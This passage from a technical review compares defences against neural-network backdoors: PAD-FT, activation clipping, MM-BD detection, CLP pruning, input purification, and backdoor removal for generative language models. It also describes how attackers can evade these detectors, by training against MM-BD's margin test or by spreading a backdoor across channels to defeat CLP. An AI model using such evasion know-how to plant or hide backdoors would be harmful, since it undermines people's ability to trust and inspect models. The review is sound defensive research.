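| Blended, 10% | 69.4 / 99.44 | 57.6 / 99.90 | 60.1 / 0.45 | 62.9 / 0.44 | 50.6 / 0.29 |
| WaNet, 5% | 71.9 / 99.94 | 61.8 / 1.26 | 62.9 / 0.39 | 65.9 / 0.12 | 62.8 / 0.07 |
| WaNet, 10% | 71.1 / 100.00 | 55.8 / 97.19 | 58.3 / 0.70 | 62.4 / 0.69 | 54.9 / 0.47 |
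| Average | 69.9 / 92.23 | 58.6 / 65.00 | 61.3 / 0.33 | 64.6 / 0.27 | 58.1 / 0.20 |

### Clipping without clean images

On CIFAR-10, clipping with selected images left an average attack success rate of 18.6%, compared with 18.7% for clipping with clean images, and lowered accuracy by less than one additional point. On CIFAR-100, clipping with selected images preserved about three points more accuracy than clipping with clean ones. This is PAD-FT's most useful result, because a defender without a clean reference set loses almost nothing in this step.

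The result doesn't show that the selected images were clean. On CIFAR-100, the target class has only 500 images of its own, so at a poison rate of 10% the 5,000 poisoned images make up about 91% of the images with its label. If the ranking were no better than chance within that class, about 23 of its 25 selected images would be poisoned. Those 23 would still be less than 1% of the whole set, which may be too few to affect the bounds much.

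The small share of the target class could also explain why clipping removed the backdoor almost completely on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. If Xu and colleagues kept MM-BM's 95% accuracy requirement, which allows 125 errors, the clipped model could misclassify all 25 target-class images on CIFAR-100 and still meet the requirement. A model that never predicts the target class has an attack success rate of zero and loses only about one point of average accuracy on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 the target class has 250 images, so misclassifying all of them would exceed the 125 errors allowed. The accuracy on the target class would show whether this explanation is right, but Xu and colleagues report only the average over all classes.

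### What tuning the last layer adds

On CIFAR-10, tuning reduced the average attack success rate from 18.6% to 8.1% and lowered accuracy by only half a point. In numbers of images, it stopped the attack on about 950 of the 9,000 test images from outside the target class and caused 51 additional errors on 10,000 ordinary ones. But these averages combine very different results at the two poison rates:

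| Dataset and poison rate | Accuracy after clipping | Accuracy after tuning | Attack success rate after clipping | Attack success rate after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 85.7% | 83.2% | 11.7% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 83.7% | 85.2% | 25.6% | 7.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | 66.7% | 62.0% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 62.4% | 54.2% | 0.45% | 0.30% |

At a poison rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, tuning lowered the attack success rate and raised accuracy. At 5%, it lowered the attack success rate by 2.9 points and accuracy by 2.5 points. This fits Min and colleagues' experiments, in which last-layer tuning worked at 10% but failed against dirty-label attacks at 5%. However, clipping had also left less of the backdoor for tuning to remove at 5%, and Xu and colleagues' figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

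Tuning did more harm than good on CIFAR-100. It lowered the average attack success rate from 0.27% to 0.20%, or by about seven images in 9,900, but it also lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, or 650 images in 10,000. The worst case was the blended attack at a poison rate of 10%, where tuning reduced the success rate from 0.44% to 0.29% and accuracy from 62.9% to 50.6%, compared with 69.4% accuracy for the victim model.

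After clipping, the CIFAR-100 models probably had no backdoor left for tuning to remove. Even a clean model assigns some images to the target class by mistake. The clipped models misclassified about 35% of ordinary test images. If these errors were spread evenly over the 99 wrong classes, each class would receive about 0.36% of the images, and the attack success rate after clipping was already below this level. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives 1.7%, so the 8.1% attack success rate after tuning still includes a real effect of the trigger.

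The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 looks like overfitting. The last layer for 100 classes has 51,300 parameters, about 20 per selected image, compared with two on CIFAR-10. Each class also has only 25 images, the easiest ones for the victim model. Karim and colleagues found that fine-tuning weights directly on little data leads to poor accuracy, mainly because of overfitting. Their method therefore keeps the weights fixed and trains on mixtures of images (MixUp).

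### The total loss of accuracy

Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.3% for the victim model to 84.2% after the finished repair. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 69.9% to 58.1%. Clipping caused 7.6 of the 8.1 points lost on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 of the 11.9 points lost on CIFAR-100, where tuning caused the rest.

A team with about an hour of computing time may be able to do better than PAD-FT on CIFAR-10. Against the patch at a poison rate of 5%, Huang and colleagues reached 85.9% accuracy by clustering, filtering and retraining, compared with 82.5% for PAD-FT. But their filter failed against WaNet, whose success rate PAD-FT reduced to about 10%.

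### Why clipping left 28% of the patch attack

Wang and colleagues reported that MM-BM reduced the success rate of a patch attack on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 1.5%. In Xu and colleagues' tests at a poison rate of 10%, the same method left an attack success rate of 28.1%, even though the patch should have been an easy case for clipping.

Xu and colleagues' bounds did more damage to ordinary activations and less to the trigger than the bounds in an earlier test by Wang and colleagues. Their model lost 4.5 points of accuracy, compared with about one point in the earlier test. Looser bounds alone therefore cannot explain why more of the backdoor survived, because they should also have preserved more accuracy. Poisoned images in the selected set cannot explain it either, since clipping on clean images gave almost exactly the same result.

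The poison rate seems to matter. In their later paper on activation clipping, Xu and colleagues tested MM-BM at a poison rate of 1%. Together with the PAD-FT experiments, this gives three rates for each attack:

| Attack success rate after MM-BM | Poison rate 1% | Poison rate 5% | Poison rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1.1% | 11.3% | 28.1% |
| Blended | 11.7% | 10.1% | 29.1% |
| WaNet | 10.1% | 13.3% | 20.2% |

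A network trained on more images that contain the trigger may spread its response to the trigger over more units, and bounds on individual units would then remove less of that response. This is a guess, and the figures come from two papers whose settings may differ in other ways.

The network architecture could also contribute. An ordinary ResNet-18 adds the shortcut to the output of a block and then applies the ReLU, so a bound after the ReLU limits the whole signal. In PreAct-ResNet18, the ReLU comes before the convolutions and most shortcuts carry the signal past it, so part of the trigger's effect might reach the next block unclipped. Wang and colleagues clipped only three layers of an ordinary ResNet-18, and the same choice of layers may not work in PreAct-ResNet18. Running MM-BM on both networks at all three poison rates would separate the two explanations.

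### How the number of selected images affects the result

Xu and colleagues varied the size of the selected set from 1,000 to 6,000 images for the patch attack on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 10%. As the set grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the attack success rate fell and then rose. With 4,000 images, accuracy was 82.0% and the attack success rate was 11.0%, compared with 85.3% and 6.6% in the main experiment, which used 2,500 images.

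They suggest that larger sets do worse because they contain more poisoned images. This explanation would require the ranking to put clean images first. But the target class has 5,000 clean images and the largest set needs only 600, so a ranking that reliably put clean images first would not run out of them.

A larger set also adds training steps per epoch, so the last layer moves further from its starting point unless the defender trains for fewer epochs. Chance could also play a role, since the test covers one attack at one poison rate. A defender does not have the trigger and so cannot repeat the test to find the best set size.

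### The claim of superiority

*PAD-FT* claims in its abstract "superior effectiveness across multiple backdoor attack methods and datasets". The tables mostly support this, but only for the attack success rate. PAD-FT had the lowest rate in ten of the twelve tests, although on CIFAR-100 its rate was only a fraction of a point below that of clipping alone. It had the highest accuracy of the defences in only one test, WaNet on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 10%. On CIFAR-100 it was less accurate than both clipping methods in every test.

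Xu and colleagues illustrate the balance between accuracy and protection with the patch attack on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 5%, where DBD had a similar attack success rate to PAD-FT but an accuracy of only 68.9%. But against the blended attack at 10%, DBD's accuracy was 6.7 points higher than PAD-FT's, and its attack success rate was only 0.8 points higher. Against WaNet at 5%, DBD was better on both measures.

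DBD's average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 is high mainly because it failed completely against the blended attack at a 5% poison rate. Without that result, its average would be 7.4%, compared with 8.2% for PAD-FT. The failure is surprising because Huang and colleagues measured only 1.7% for DBD against a blended attack at the same poison rate. The network and training settings may explain the difference, but DBD also succeeded in Xu and colleagues' own test when they doubled the poison rate. Results this erratic can't support a ranking without several runs from different random starting points.

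Xu and colleagues compared PAD-FT with no method that fine-tunes the whole network, although they present it as an alternative to such methods. The tests by Zhu and colleagues allow a rough comparison, since they also used PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 10%. Their methods had 2,500 clean images:

| Attack success rate | Plain fine-tuning, clean images | FT-SAM, clean images | PAD-FT, selected images |
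|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1.7% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Blended | 82.2% | 4.9% | 6.6% |
| WaNet | 1.3% | 1.0% | 8.9% |

FT-SAM defended better than PAD-FT against all three attacks and lost much less accuracy, so a defender who can obtain clean images has little reason to use PAD-FT. PAD-FT did far better than plain fine-tuning against the blended attack, even without clean images. The results don't include a test of FT-SAM on the images PAD-FT selects. Such a test would show whether FT-SAM's advantage comes from clean images or from training all layers. This combination would also give a defender without clean data a direct alternative to PAD-FT.

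### Missing measurements and later work

PAD-FT has no published run times, but speeds that other researchers measured on an RTX 3090 suggest that its three steps take between one and a half and four minutes on CIFAR-10. The clipping time is the most uncertain, because Wang and colleagues measured it with fewer images.

The paper also doesn't report how many selected images were poisoned, how much the results vary between runs, or how many triggered images the repaired model assigns to their true class. All three attacks change labels, and Xu and colleagues did not test clean-label attacks or attackers who know the defence and try to keep activations low or make poisoned images look typical. They used only two datasets of tiny images, whereas Karim and colleagues tested their method on 11 datasets, including ImageNet, videos, three-dimensional shapes and film subtitles.

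No independent test of PAD-FT appears to have been published. Newer repair methods have moved away from tuning only the last layer. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance Driven Detoxification* (2025) reports that plain fine-tuning often gets stuck among weights for which the loss on backdoored examples is still low, so the backdoor survives. Its method, *D3*, therefore moves the model away from its original weights. In tests with seven attacks, D3 matched and often outperformed eight other post-training defences. PAD-FT has little scope to do the same because it changes only the last layer's weights.

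*Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) also combines several steps. After a first stage of training, the method removes the channels whose weights for the backdoor class have changed most, so that later fine-tuning is less likely to reactivate the backdoor. Its developers tested it on convolutional networks and vision transformers, using datasets up to the size of ImageNet. For nine ordinary attacks, they report much lower success rates and no loss of model accuracy. They also tested the method on three backdoors that stay dormant until the user compresses the model by rounding or pruning its weights. Like the PAD-FT results, these come from the method's own developers, but they cover far more kinds of model and attack.

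### When to stop after clipping

The defender should save the clipped model's last layer before tuning it, because restoring that layer undoes the third step completely.

On these figures, stopping after clipping is the better choice for a dataset like CIFAR-100, which has many classes and only a few dozen selected images in each. Before stopping, the defender should check whether clipping has disabled one class by counting how often the clipped model predicts each class on the training images. If it has, and the selected images of that class are mostly poisoned, tuning would be a poor remedy until the defender finds better images.

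With ten classes and a poison rate of about 10%, tuning is worthwhile. The defender doesn't know the rate but can sometimes estimate it from the class sizes. If the classes should be the same size and one has twice as many images as the others, the rate is probably close to 10%.

At a poison rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, whether tuning is worthwhile depends on how much more harm a successful attack does than an ordinary error. Tuning prevented 2.9 successful attacks per 100 triggered images and caused 2.5 additional errors per 100 ordinary ones. If one input in a thousand carries the trigger, a successful attack must do about 870 times as much harm as an ordinary error for tuning to be worthwhile. Tuning would hardly ever be worthwhile for a system that sorts holiday photographs, but it might be for a door lock that recognises faces. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding factor is about 90,000.

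A defender who has found triggered images in the training data can also run them through the clipped model. If the model still assigns fewer than 5% of them to the attacker's class, little of the backdoor is left for tuning to remove. If it assigns many of them to that class, the defender can tune the last layer and test again, preferably with triggered images that were not in the selected set.

The accuracy lost in tuning is easier to estimate. In an attack with one target class, the labels in all the other classes are correct, and the defender has tens of thousands of images from those classes that PAD-FT did not select. The defender can compare the accuracy of the clipped and tuned models on these images. The measured drop will probably understate the loss, because the victim model was trained on the images, but a drop of several percentage points would be reason enough to return to the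 clipped model.

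## Detecting and removing a backdoor without any training data

A defender who has only the victim model's weights, or who can only query the model, cannot use PAD-FT. A defender with the weights can still search for signs of a backdoor or remove suspicious parts of the network, and one limited to queries can alter each input before sending it to the model.

### MM-BD: looking for a class with an abnormal margin

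MM-BD, the detector that Wang and colleagues developed alongside MM-BM, relies on the unusually large margin that a backdoor tends to give the target class. It needs no images because it constructs its own. For each class c, it searches for the input x with the largest margin:

r_c = maxₓ [ g_c(x) − max_{k≠c} g_k(x) ]

Here g_c is again the logit of class c. As in MMAC, the search starts from random pixels. MM-BD uses 30 starting images per class and keeps the largest margin it finds.

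Maximising only the logit of each class would be simpler but would cause false alarms. In a clean model trained on Tiny-ImageNet, an image optimised for "plunger" also received a high logit for "drumstick", probably because the two objects look alike, so the margin of "plunger" was small. If many classes have a similar neighbour, a class without one stands out even when the model has no backdoor. Maximising the margin directly gives most classes a fairly large value.

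MM-BD then tests whether the largest of these values, r_max, is an outlier. It sets r_max aside and fits a gamma distribution, which describes positive numbers, to the values of the other classes. H₀(r_max) is the probability that a value drawn from this distribution is no larger than r_max. With K classes, the p-value is

p = 1 − H₀(r_max)^(K−1)

The exponent is needed because the largest of many ordinary values is often large by chance. With 10 classes and H₀(r_max) = 0.999, the p-value is 1 − 0.999⁹, or about 0.009. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so MM-BD reports a backdoor and identifies the class with the largest margin as the target. With 100 classes, the same H₀(r_max) gives a p-value of about 0.094, so MM-BD reports no backdoor.

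### Detection rates and false alarms

Wang and colleagues tested MM-BD on sets of 10 to 30 models. They counted a detection as correct only if MM-BD also named the right target class. The attacks in this table used images from several source classes:

| Dataset | Classes | Clean models wrongly flagged | Patch detected | Single pixel detected | Chessboard detected | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
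| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 13.3% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 27 s |
| GTSRB | 43 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 37 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 115 s |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 0% | 90% | Not tested | Not tested | 503 s |

Detection is harder when the attacker poisons images from a single source class. On CIFAR-10, the average detection rate for five triggers was about 85% with one source class and 98% with several.

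Detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger depend more on its type. PT-RED, which looks for small changes spread over the pixels, found all the single-pixel backdoors on CIFAR-10 but only 13% of the patch backdoors. It also needed 100 clean images per class. Neural Cleanse used 10 clean images per class, took about five minutes and wrongly flagged 43% of the clean models.

A threshold of 0.05 should produce false alarms for 5% of clean models, but on CIFAR-10 the rate was more than twice as high. Wang and colleagues explain that nine values are too few to estimate the distribution reliably. Leaving out the largest value probably adds to the problem, because in a clean model that value is an ordinary one, and the distribution fitted without it is too narrow.

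Across all the CIFAR-10 models tested, MM-BD detected 91.3% of the backdoors at a threshold of 0.05, with a false-alarm rate of 11.3%. At a stricter threshold of 0.005, it still detected 82.3% and raised no false alarms. The stricter setting makes more sense for someone who screens many downloaded models. If 100 out of 10,000 models had a backdoor, MM-BD at a threshold of 0.05 would flag about 91 of them, along with about 1,120 clean models.

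### When the margin is misleading

A clean model can have one abnormally large margin if one class had far more training images than the others. Wang and colleagues trained models on 1,000 images from each of nine CIFAR-10 classes and a larger number of truck images. MM-BD correctly found no backdoor when the surplus of trucks was moderate, but wrongly detected one when the imbalance was severe. The researchers suggest this matters less in practice because developers commonly compensate for uneven classes by sampling rare classes more often during training.

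MM-BD can detect a backdoor without the class imbalance that dirty-label poisoning creates by enlarging the target class. The researchers tested this with a poisoned training set containing 4,000 images in every class, and MM-BD still detected the backdoor, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷.

Some clean models also respond to a simple pattern as if an attacker had planted it, because the examples in a class share a very regular feature. Wang and colleagues suspect that this happens with point clouds, which represent objects as points in space. On point-cloud models, MM-BD detected seven of ten backdoors and wrongly flagged two of ten clean models. On models that recognise spoken commands, it made no mistakes across ten clean and ten backdoored models.

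The statistical test assumes that only one class is a target. In an all-to-all attack, every class is a target, which leaves no ordinary margins for comparison. The margins are still larger than in clean models, so a defender who has clean models for a similar task could set a fixed threshold. Most users of a downloaded model have no such models.

Weak backdoors also tend to escape detection. With a clean-label attack, MM-BD detected one of ten models when the attack success rate was 11%, six when it was 65%, and all ten when it was 94%. Missing a weak backdoor does less harm than missing a strong one, but the four models missed at 65% are still dangerous.

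An attacker who controls training can hide a strong backdoor as well. Wang and colleagues added the target class's largest margin to the training loss, so that training reduced it, and rewarded large margins in the other classes. The resulting model had an attack success rate of 96.0% and an accuracy of 88.8%, about three points below normal. MM-BD missed the backdoor, giving the model a p-value of 0.34. One pass through the data took nearly 11 hours, compared with 35 minutes for a full run of ordinary training, but a determined attacker could accept the delay. Someone who only contributes poisoned images can't change the loss, so a finding of no backdoor from MM-BD is more reassuring for a model that a trusted team trained on doubtful data than for a model from a stranger.

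### CLP: pruning the most sensitive channels

A user who finds a backdoor and has no alternative model has to repair the one they have, and MM-BM needs clean images for that. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) proposed channel Lipschitzness based pruning (CLP), which repairs a model using only its weights. CLP removes channels, the outputs of individual convolutional filters, that can change unusually strongly in response to a small change in the image.

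The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest number L for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for all inputs x and x′. If L is 3 and two images differ by 0.1, the outputs differ by at most 0.3. A trigger has to change the output a great deal while changing the image only a little, so the channels that detect it should have a large constant.

Calculating the exact constant of a channel deep in the network is difficult, but the weights give an upper bound. For a layer with weight matrix W, the largest possible amplification is the spectral norm:

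σ(W) = max ‖Wz‖ / ‖z‖, over all vectors z other than zero

ReLU never increases the difference between two values, so the bound for channel k in layer l is the product of the amplifications along the way:

σ(Wₖ⁽ˡ⁾) · σ(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) · … · σ(W⁽¹⁾)

Wₖ⁽ˡ⁾ contains that channel's weights. The other factors are the same for every channel in a layer, so CLP only has to compare the channels' values of σ(Wₖ⁽ˡ⁾). CLP includes the rescaling from batch normalisation, a step that often follows a convolution, and approximates σ by reshaping the filter's weights into a small matrix.

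To check the idea, Zheng and colleagues measured how much a patch trigger changed the output of each channel in a ResNet-18. In some layers a few channels reacted extremely strongly, and most of these also had abnormally high bounds. A defender without the trigger can't repeat this measurement but can calculate the bounds from the weights.

CLP removes a channel by setting its weights to zero if

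σ(Wₖ) > μ + u · s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation within the layer, and u is the only setting. In a layer of 64 channels, suppose that 63 have a value of 1 and one has a value of 3. The mean is 1.03 and the standard deviation 0.25, so with u = 3 the threshold is 1.78, and CLP removes the outlier. If the values followed a normal distribution, u = 3 would remove only about six of the 4,800 channels in a clean ResNet-18.

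### Results and weak points of CLP

Zheng and colleagues used ResNet-18, a poison rate of 10%, and u = 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny-ImageNet. The input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each image:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: accuracy before and after | CIFAR-10: attack success rate after | Tiny-ImageNet: accuracy before and after | Tiny-ImageNet: attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
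| Patch | 93.9%, 93.5% | 1.4% | 63.0%, 62.9% | 0.6% |
| Blended | 94.2%, 94.1% | 1.9% | 63.3%, 63.1% | 0.7% |
| WaNet | 94.5%, 94.1% | 0.6% | 60.8%, 59.5% | 1.6% |
| Clean-label | 93.1%, 91.9% | 2.8% | 64.9%, 64.7% | 0.4% |
| Input-aware | 93.9%, 92.8% | 9.9% | 61.4%, 59.1% | 8.7% |
| Average of seven attacks | 94.0%, 93.4% | 2.8% | 63.4%, 62.4% | 1.9% |

The calculation took 2.9 seconds on an ordinary processor. On Tiny-ImageNet, plain fine-tuning and NAD left average attack success rates of 55.9% and 62.1% with 1,000 clean images. That was only five images for each of the 200 classes, so the comparison favours a method that needs no clean images.

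CLP's figures are far better than PAD-FT's. On CIFAR-10 at the same poison rate, PAD-FT left attack success rates of 6.6% to 8.9% for the patch, blended and warp attacks and lowered accuracy by an average of 6.8 points. CLP lowered accuracy by 0.3 points for the same three attacks. The networks and training settings differ, and each team tested its own method. Even so, the PAD-FT paper should have included CLP in its comparison, since CLP also works without clean data and had been available for two years.

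CLP was less effective against the input-aware attack and against a clean-label attack at a low poison rate. Zheng and colleagues report that the clean-label attack still had a success rate of about 10% after CLP when the poison rate was 1%. (Their table lists this result under a poison rate of 10%, apparently because two rows are swapped.) They suspect that the bounds of the backdoor channels are less extreme in this attack.

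Choosing u is a more practical problem. As Zheng and colleagues lowered it, the attack success rate usually collapsed well before accuracy began to fall, so a range of values worked. But the range varies between attacks and networks. The best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which failed on other networks, and they recommend 3 to 4 in general. A defender without any images can't measure even the accuracy, so they have to rely on this recommendation without testing it.

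The threshold also assumes that backdoor channels are rare. In the example with 64 channels, suppose that seven channels, rather than one, have a value of 3. The mean rises to 1.22 and the standard deviation to 0.62, so the threshold is 3.09 and CLP removes nothing. CLP would still remove nothing if the seven values were 30, because the threshold would rise to 31.3. In general, m equal outliers among K channels lie √((K − m)/m) standard deviations above the mean, however large they are. With u = 3, CLP therefore misses them if they make up at least a tenth of the layer. An attacker who spreads the backdoor evenly enough, as in the Grond attack, can try to exploit this.

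### Clean & Compact: lowering the rank of the weights

*Clean & Compact* (2024) removes parts of a layer's weight matrix instead of whole channels. Any matrix W is a sum of simple components:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + sᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each component responds to one input direction v, scales it by s, and outputs the result along direction u. The number of components, r, is the rank. Some components are more sensitive to triggers than others, so the method lowers the rank to clean and compress the network at the same time.

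With 100 components, two smaller matrices with 512,000 numbers in total can replace the 2.4 million weights of ResNet-18's last convolutional layer.

Ordinary compression keeps the components with the largest s. If backdoor channels amplify their inputs unusually strongly, as Zheng and colleagues found, these could be the components that carry the backdoor. A compressed network may therefore lose little accuracy and still contain the backdoor.

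### SemPurify: redrawing every input

A defender with query access can't prune anything. SemPurify, a method by Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, instead tries to destroy the trigger in the image while keeping its content. It treats every image in the same way, because the defender doesn't know which ones carry a trigger:

1. An image-tagging model extracts a list of tags and a more detailed numerical description of the image.
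2. A simple transformation, such as blurring, damages the trigger along with the fine detail.
3. An image generator restores the detail. It starts from noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the blurred image, the tags and the numerical description.

In one example, a patch made the classifier label a photograph of a church as "dog". The tagging model still returned words such as "clock", "church tower" and "stone building", and none that suggested a dog. The patch affected only the backdoored classifier, so the generator received an accurate description.

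Yu and colleagues tested five attacks at a poison rate of 5% on ResNet-34. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, which they used at a resolution of 256 by 256 pixels. The figures are averages:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before and after | Attack success rate before and after | Robust accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.5%, 86.3% | 99.9%, 1.2% | 10.1%, 85.0% |
| GTSRB | 98.1%, 90.8% | 99.8%, 2.4% | 5.9%, 85.8% |
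| Imagenette | 86.0%, 83.7% | 89.9%, 3.2% | 18.8%, 82.6% |

After purification, the classifier recovered the true class of most triggered images. The robust accuracy of 10.1% before purification came almost entirely from images that already belonged to the target class. Clean accuracy fell more for road signs, by over seven points. With the warp attack, it fell from 98.1% to 81.6%. Many of these signs differ only in a number or a small symbol, which blurring and redrawing can easily damage.

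The researchers also compared the two kinds of guidance, tags and a numerical description, on Imagenette. With tags alone, the attack success rate was below 0.4% for the patch, blended and warp attacks, but clean accuracy was only 66% to 71%, because a generator that works mainly from a list of words removes much of the picture along with the trigger. The numerical description restored most of the accuracy. Adding the tags to it helped mainly when the trigger was itself a picture, a faint cartoon elephant. The results for the warp attack are less certain, because the paper reports a robust accuracy of 82.3% in one table and 76.9% in another for what appears to be the same test.

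SemPurify took 0.51 seconds per image on an A100, a graphics card for data centres, and needed 5.8 gigabytes of memory. ZIP, an older method that also uses an image generator, took about twice as long, and two other methods took more than 12 seconds per image. SemPurify would need about 14 hours to process 100,000 images.

It also requires a trustworthy tagging model and generator, both trained on large collections of other people's images. Yu and colleagues assume that the attacker has not tampered with the tagging model. Such models are easy to find for everyday photographs, but a general-purpose generator might invent or remove important details in X-rays or microscope images.

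### ODPure: a vote among 45 versions of a scene

An object detector returns many detections for one image, each with a box, a class and a confidence score. A backdoor can change an object's class, remove the object from the output, or produce a box where there is no object. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that counters all three without access to the detector's weights or training data.

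It applies 15 kinds of corruption to the image, including noise, blur, artificial snow and JPEG compression, each at three strengths. An image generator restores the 45 damaged copies, and the detector processes each of them. The method then groups boxes of the same class that lie close together, using the distance

D = (1 − overlap) + distance between the centres

The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and the distance between their centres is scaled to between 0 and 1. Two boxes count as neighbours if D is at most 0.5. ODPure keeps an object if at least ten detections form a dense group, and returns the box with the highest confidence in that group.

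Suppose the detector finds a real car in 40 copies, in boxes that overlap by about 80%. Their distance is little more than 0.2, so they form a group. A false pedestrian that appears in only six copies falls short of the required ten detections, so ODPure drops it. This works because different corruptions affect triggers unevenly. In one test, defocus blur reduced the attack success rate to 34.5%, while changing the contrast hardly affected it. All the corruptions made real objects harder to detect, but to a more similar degree.

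Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a detector finds objects and assigns them the right class. The following results are for COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, with two detectors. The main trigger was a chessboard patch. The last column comes from a separate test with a small white square:

| Attack and detector | mAP before and after | Attack success rate before and after | Attack success rate after, white square |
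|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class, YOLOv5 | 0.4%, 52.0% | 94.6%, 1.5% | 62.3% |
| Wrong class, Faster R-CNN | 6.3%, 47.0% | 91.9%, 16.3% | 70.9% |
| Disappearance, YOLOv5 | 52.4%, 54.1% | 99.9%, 25.4% | 56.4% |
| Disappearance, Faster R-CNN | 50.3%, 51.4% | 81.7%, 28.0% | 38.5% |
| False object, YOLOv5 | 52.8%, 54.4% | 99.8%, 0.0% | 57.0% |
| False object, Faster R-CNN | 49.1%, 49.5% | 95.4%, 0.0% | 51.2% |

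ODPure removed all the false objects, but about a quarter of the disappearance attacks still succeeded. In driving, failing to detect a pedestrian is usually more dangerous than a false detection.

The white square is a serious weakness for ODPure because it has no texture for noise or blur to destroy, and the generator may restore it as part of the scene. Zeng, Duan and colleagues write that ODPure lowers the success rate by over 60% even with this trigger, but the relative reduction in their own figures is at most 56%, and only 22% to 34% for changed classes on COCO. Such a trigger is not unusual, since the yellow Post-it on the stop sign was also a plain square.

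Each image takes about 15 seconds to process on an RTX 3090, nearly all of it spent on restoration. At that rate, one second of video at 30 frames per second would take seven and a half minutes. The researchers therefore recommend the current version for offline checks and for cleaning datasets, and hope that faster generators will make it suitable for vehicles.

Using one restored copy instead of 45 would take less computation and might work almost as well in some cases. Against the disappearance attack on COCO, a single copy with defocus blur left an attack success rate of 30.0%, compared with 25.4% for all 45. On VOC, a smaller dataset, the figures were 37.4% and 20.8%. But the researchers chose this blur because they had already seen that it worked best against their trigger, and a defender would have to guess. The restoration step is still necessary, because without it the attack success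 rate on COCO was 94.5%.

### Language models without a clean reference

A generative language model writes text instead of choosing from a short list of classes, so there is no small set of margins for MM-BD to compare. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, by Li and Kim (2026), addresses this case. The "clean reference" in the title is a clean model to compare with the suspicious one, not a set of clean examples.

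Li and Kim found that a language model stores the association between a trigger and the attacker's output redundantly, so removing one copy may leave the backdoor working. Their method, which they compare to immunisation, creates several variants of the suspicious model by planting known backdoors in it. Changes that recur across the variants form a general signature of backdoors. The method neutralises the parts of the suspicious model that match this signature, so the defender does not need to find the real trigger.

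On their project page, Li and Kim report that the method works against at least five types of attack and preserves the quality of the generated text. The approach depends on the real backdoor resembling the synthetic ones, so an attacker who knows the method could look for a backdoor that leaves different traces. Making the variants also takes much more work than CLP, which only analyses the existing weights.

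Other repairs for language models rely on different outside resources. *Lethe* (2025) trains a benign model on a small clean dataset, less than 10% of the training examples, and merges its weights with those of the backdoored model to dilute the backdoor. *Plato's Form* (2026) derives typical backdoor directions from the differences between pairs of clean and backdoored models, then weakens the parts of a suspicious model's weights that point the same way. This suits a service that repairs many models, since it can reuse the directions. On two language models, the method balanced removing backdoors and preserving performance better than six other methods.

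*Simulate and Eliminate* needs no clean model. If the defender knows the trigger, fine-tuning overwrites the model's response to it. If the defender doesn't know the trigger, the method first simulates one and overwrites the response to that. The result then depends on how well the simulated trigger substitutes for the real one.

### What each method needs and when its cost falls due

The methods for image models differ from PAD-FT in what the defender must hold, and in whether the defender pays once or for every prediction:

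| Method | What the defender needs | Cost before use | Extra cost per image in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD (detection only) | Weights | 27 seconds for 10 classes, about 8 minutes for 200 | None |
| CLP | Weights | About 3 seconds | None |
| Clean & Compact | Weights | Decomposing and reducing the weight matrices | None; the smaller network may be faster |
| SemPurify | Queries, a trusted tagging model and a trusted generator | None, if both models already exist | 0.5 seconds |
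| ODPure | Queries to an object detector and a trusted generator | None, if the generator already exists | 15 seconds |
| PAD-FT | Weights and the poisoned training data | An estimated 1.5 to 4 minutes | None |

After about 470 images, SemPurify has used as much computing time as the slower estimate for PAD-FT, although the two were timed on different graphics cards. Purifying inputs therefore best suits a model that the defender rarely uses or can't modify. It also leaves the backdoor in place, so an image that bypasses purification can still activate it.

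A defender who has the weights and the poisoned training data should try CLP before PAD-FT. CLP takes seconds and uses no images, so poisoned ones can't mislead it. Its main practical problem is choosing u, which the training data can solve. The defender can start with a high u, lower it until accuracy on the training images begins to fall, then return to the previous value. If MM-BD has identified a target class, the defender can leave that class out when measuring accuracy. This combination is untested, but a sudden drop in accuracy should be visible even on images the model was trained on.

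## Checking whether the backdoor is gone and what the repair cost

A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure a repaired model's attack success rate, and can only estimate it roughly from triggered images found in the training data. If the model assigns none of 20 such images to the attacker's class, the true rate could still be 14%, because a backdoor with that success rate would fail on all 20 images about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ = 0.049). With 100 images, the corresponding rate is 3%.

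### Rehearsing the repair on a known backdoor

The defender can plant a backdoor of their own, run the planned repair on it and measure the result. If the repair selects its own images, as PAD-FT does, the rehearsal has to start with the data:

1. Choose a trigger and a target class. Set some images aside for testing, put the trigger on 5% or 10% of the rest, relabel them and keep a list.
2. Train a new network on this dataset with the same architecture and settings as the suspicious model.
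3. Measure accuracy and attack success rate before the repair.
4. Run every step of the repair with the settings intended for the real model.
5. Measure both rates again, and count how many planted images the repair selected as clean.

A quicker version trains a copy of the suspicious model on the altered data for a few more epochs. This saves most of the computation, but a backdoor added to a finished network may be easier or harder to remove than one learned from the start.

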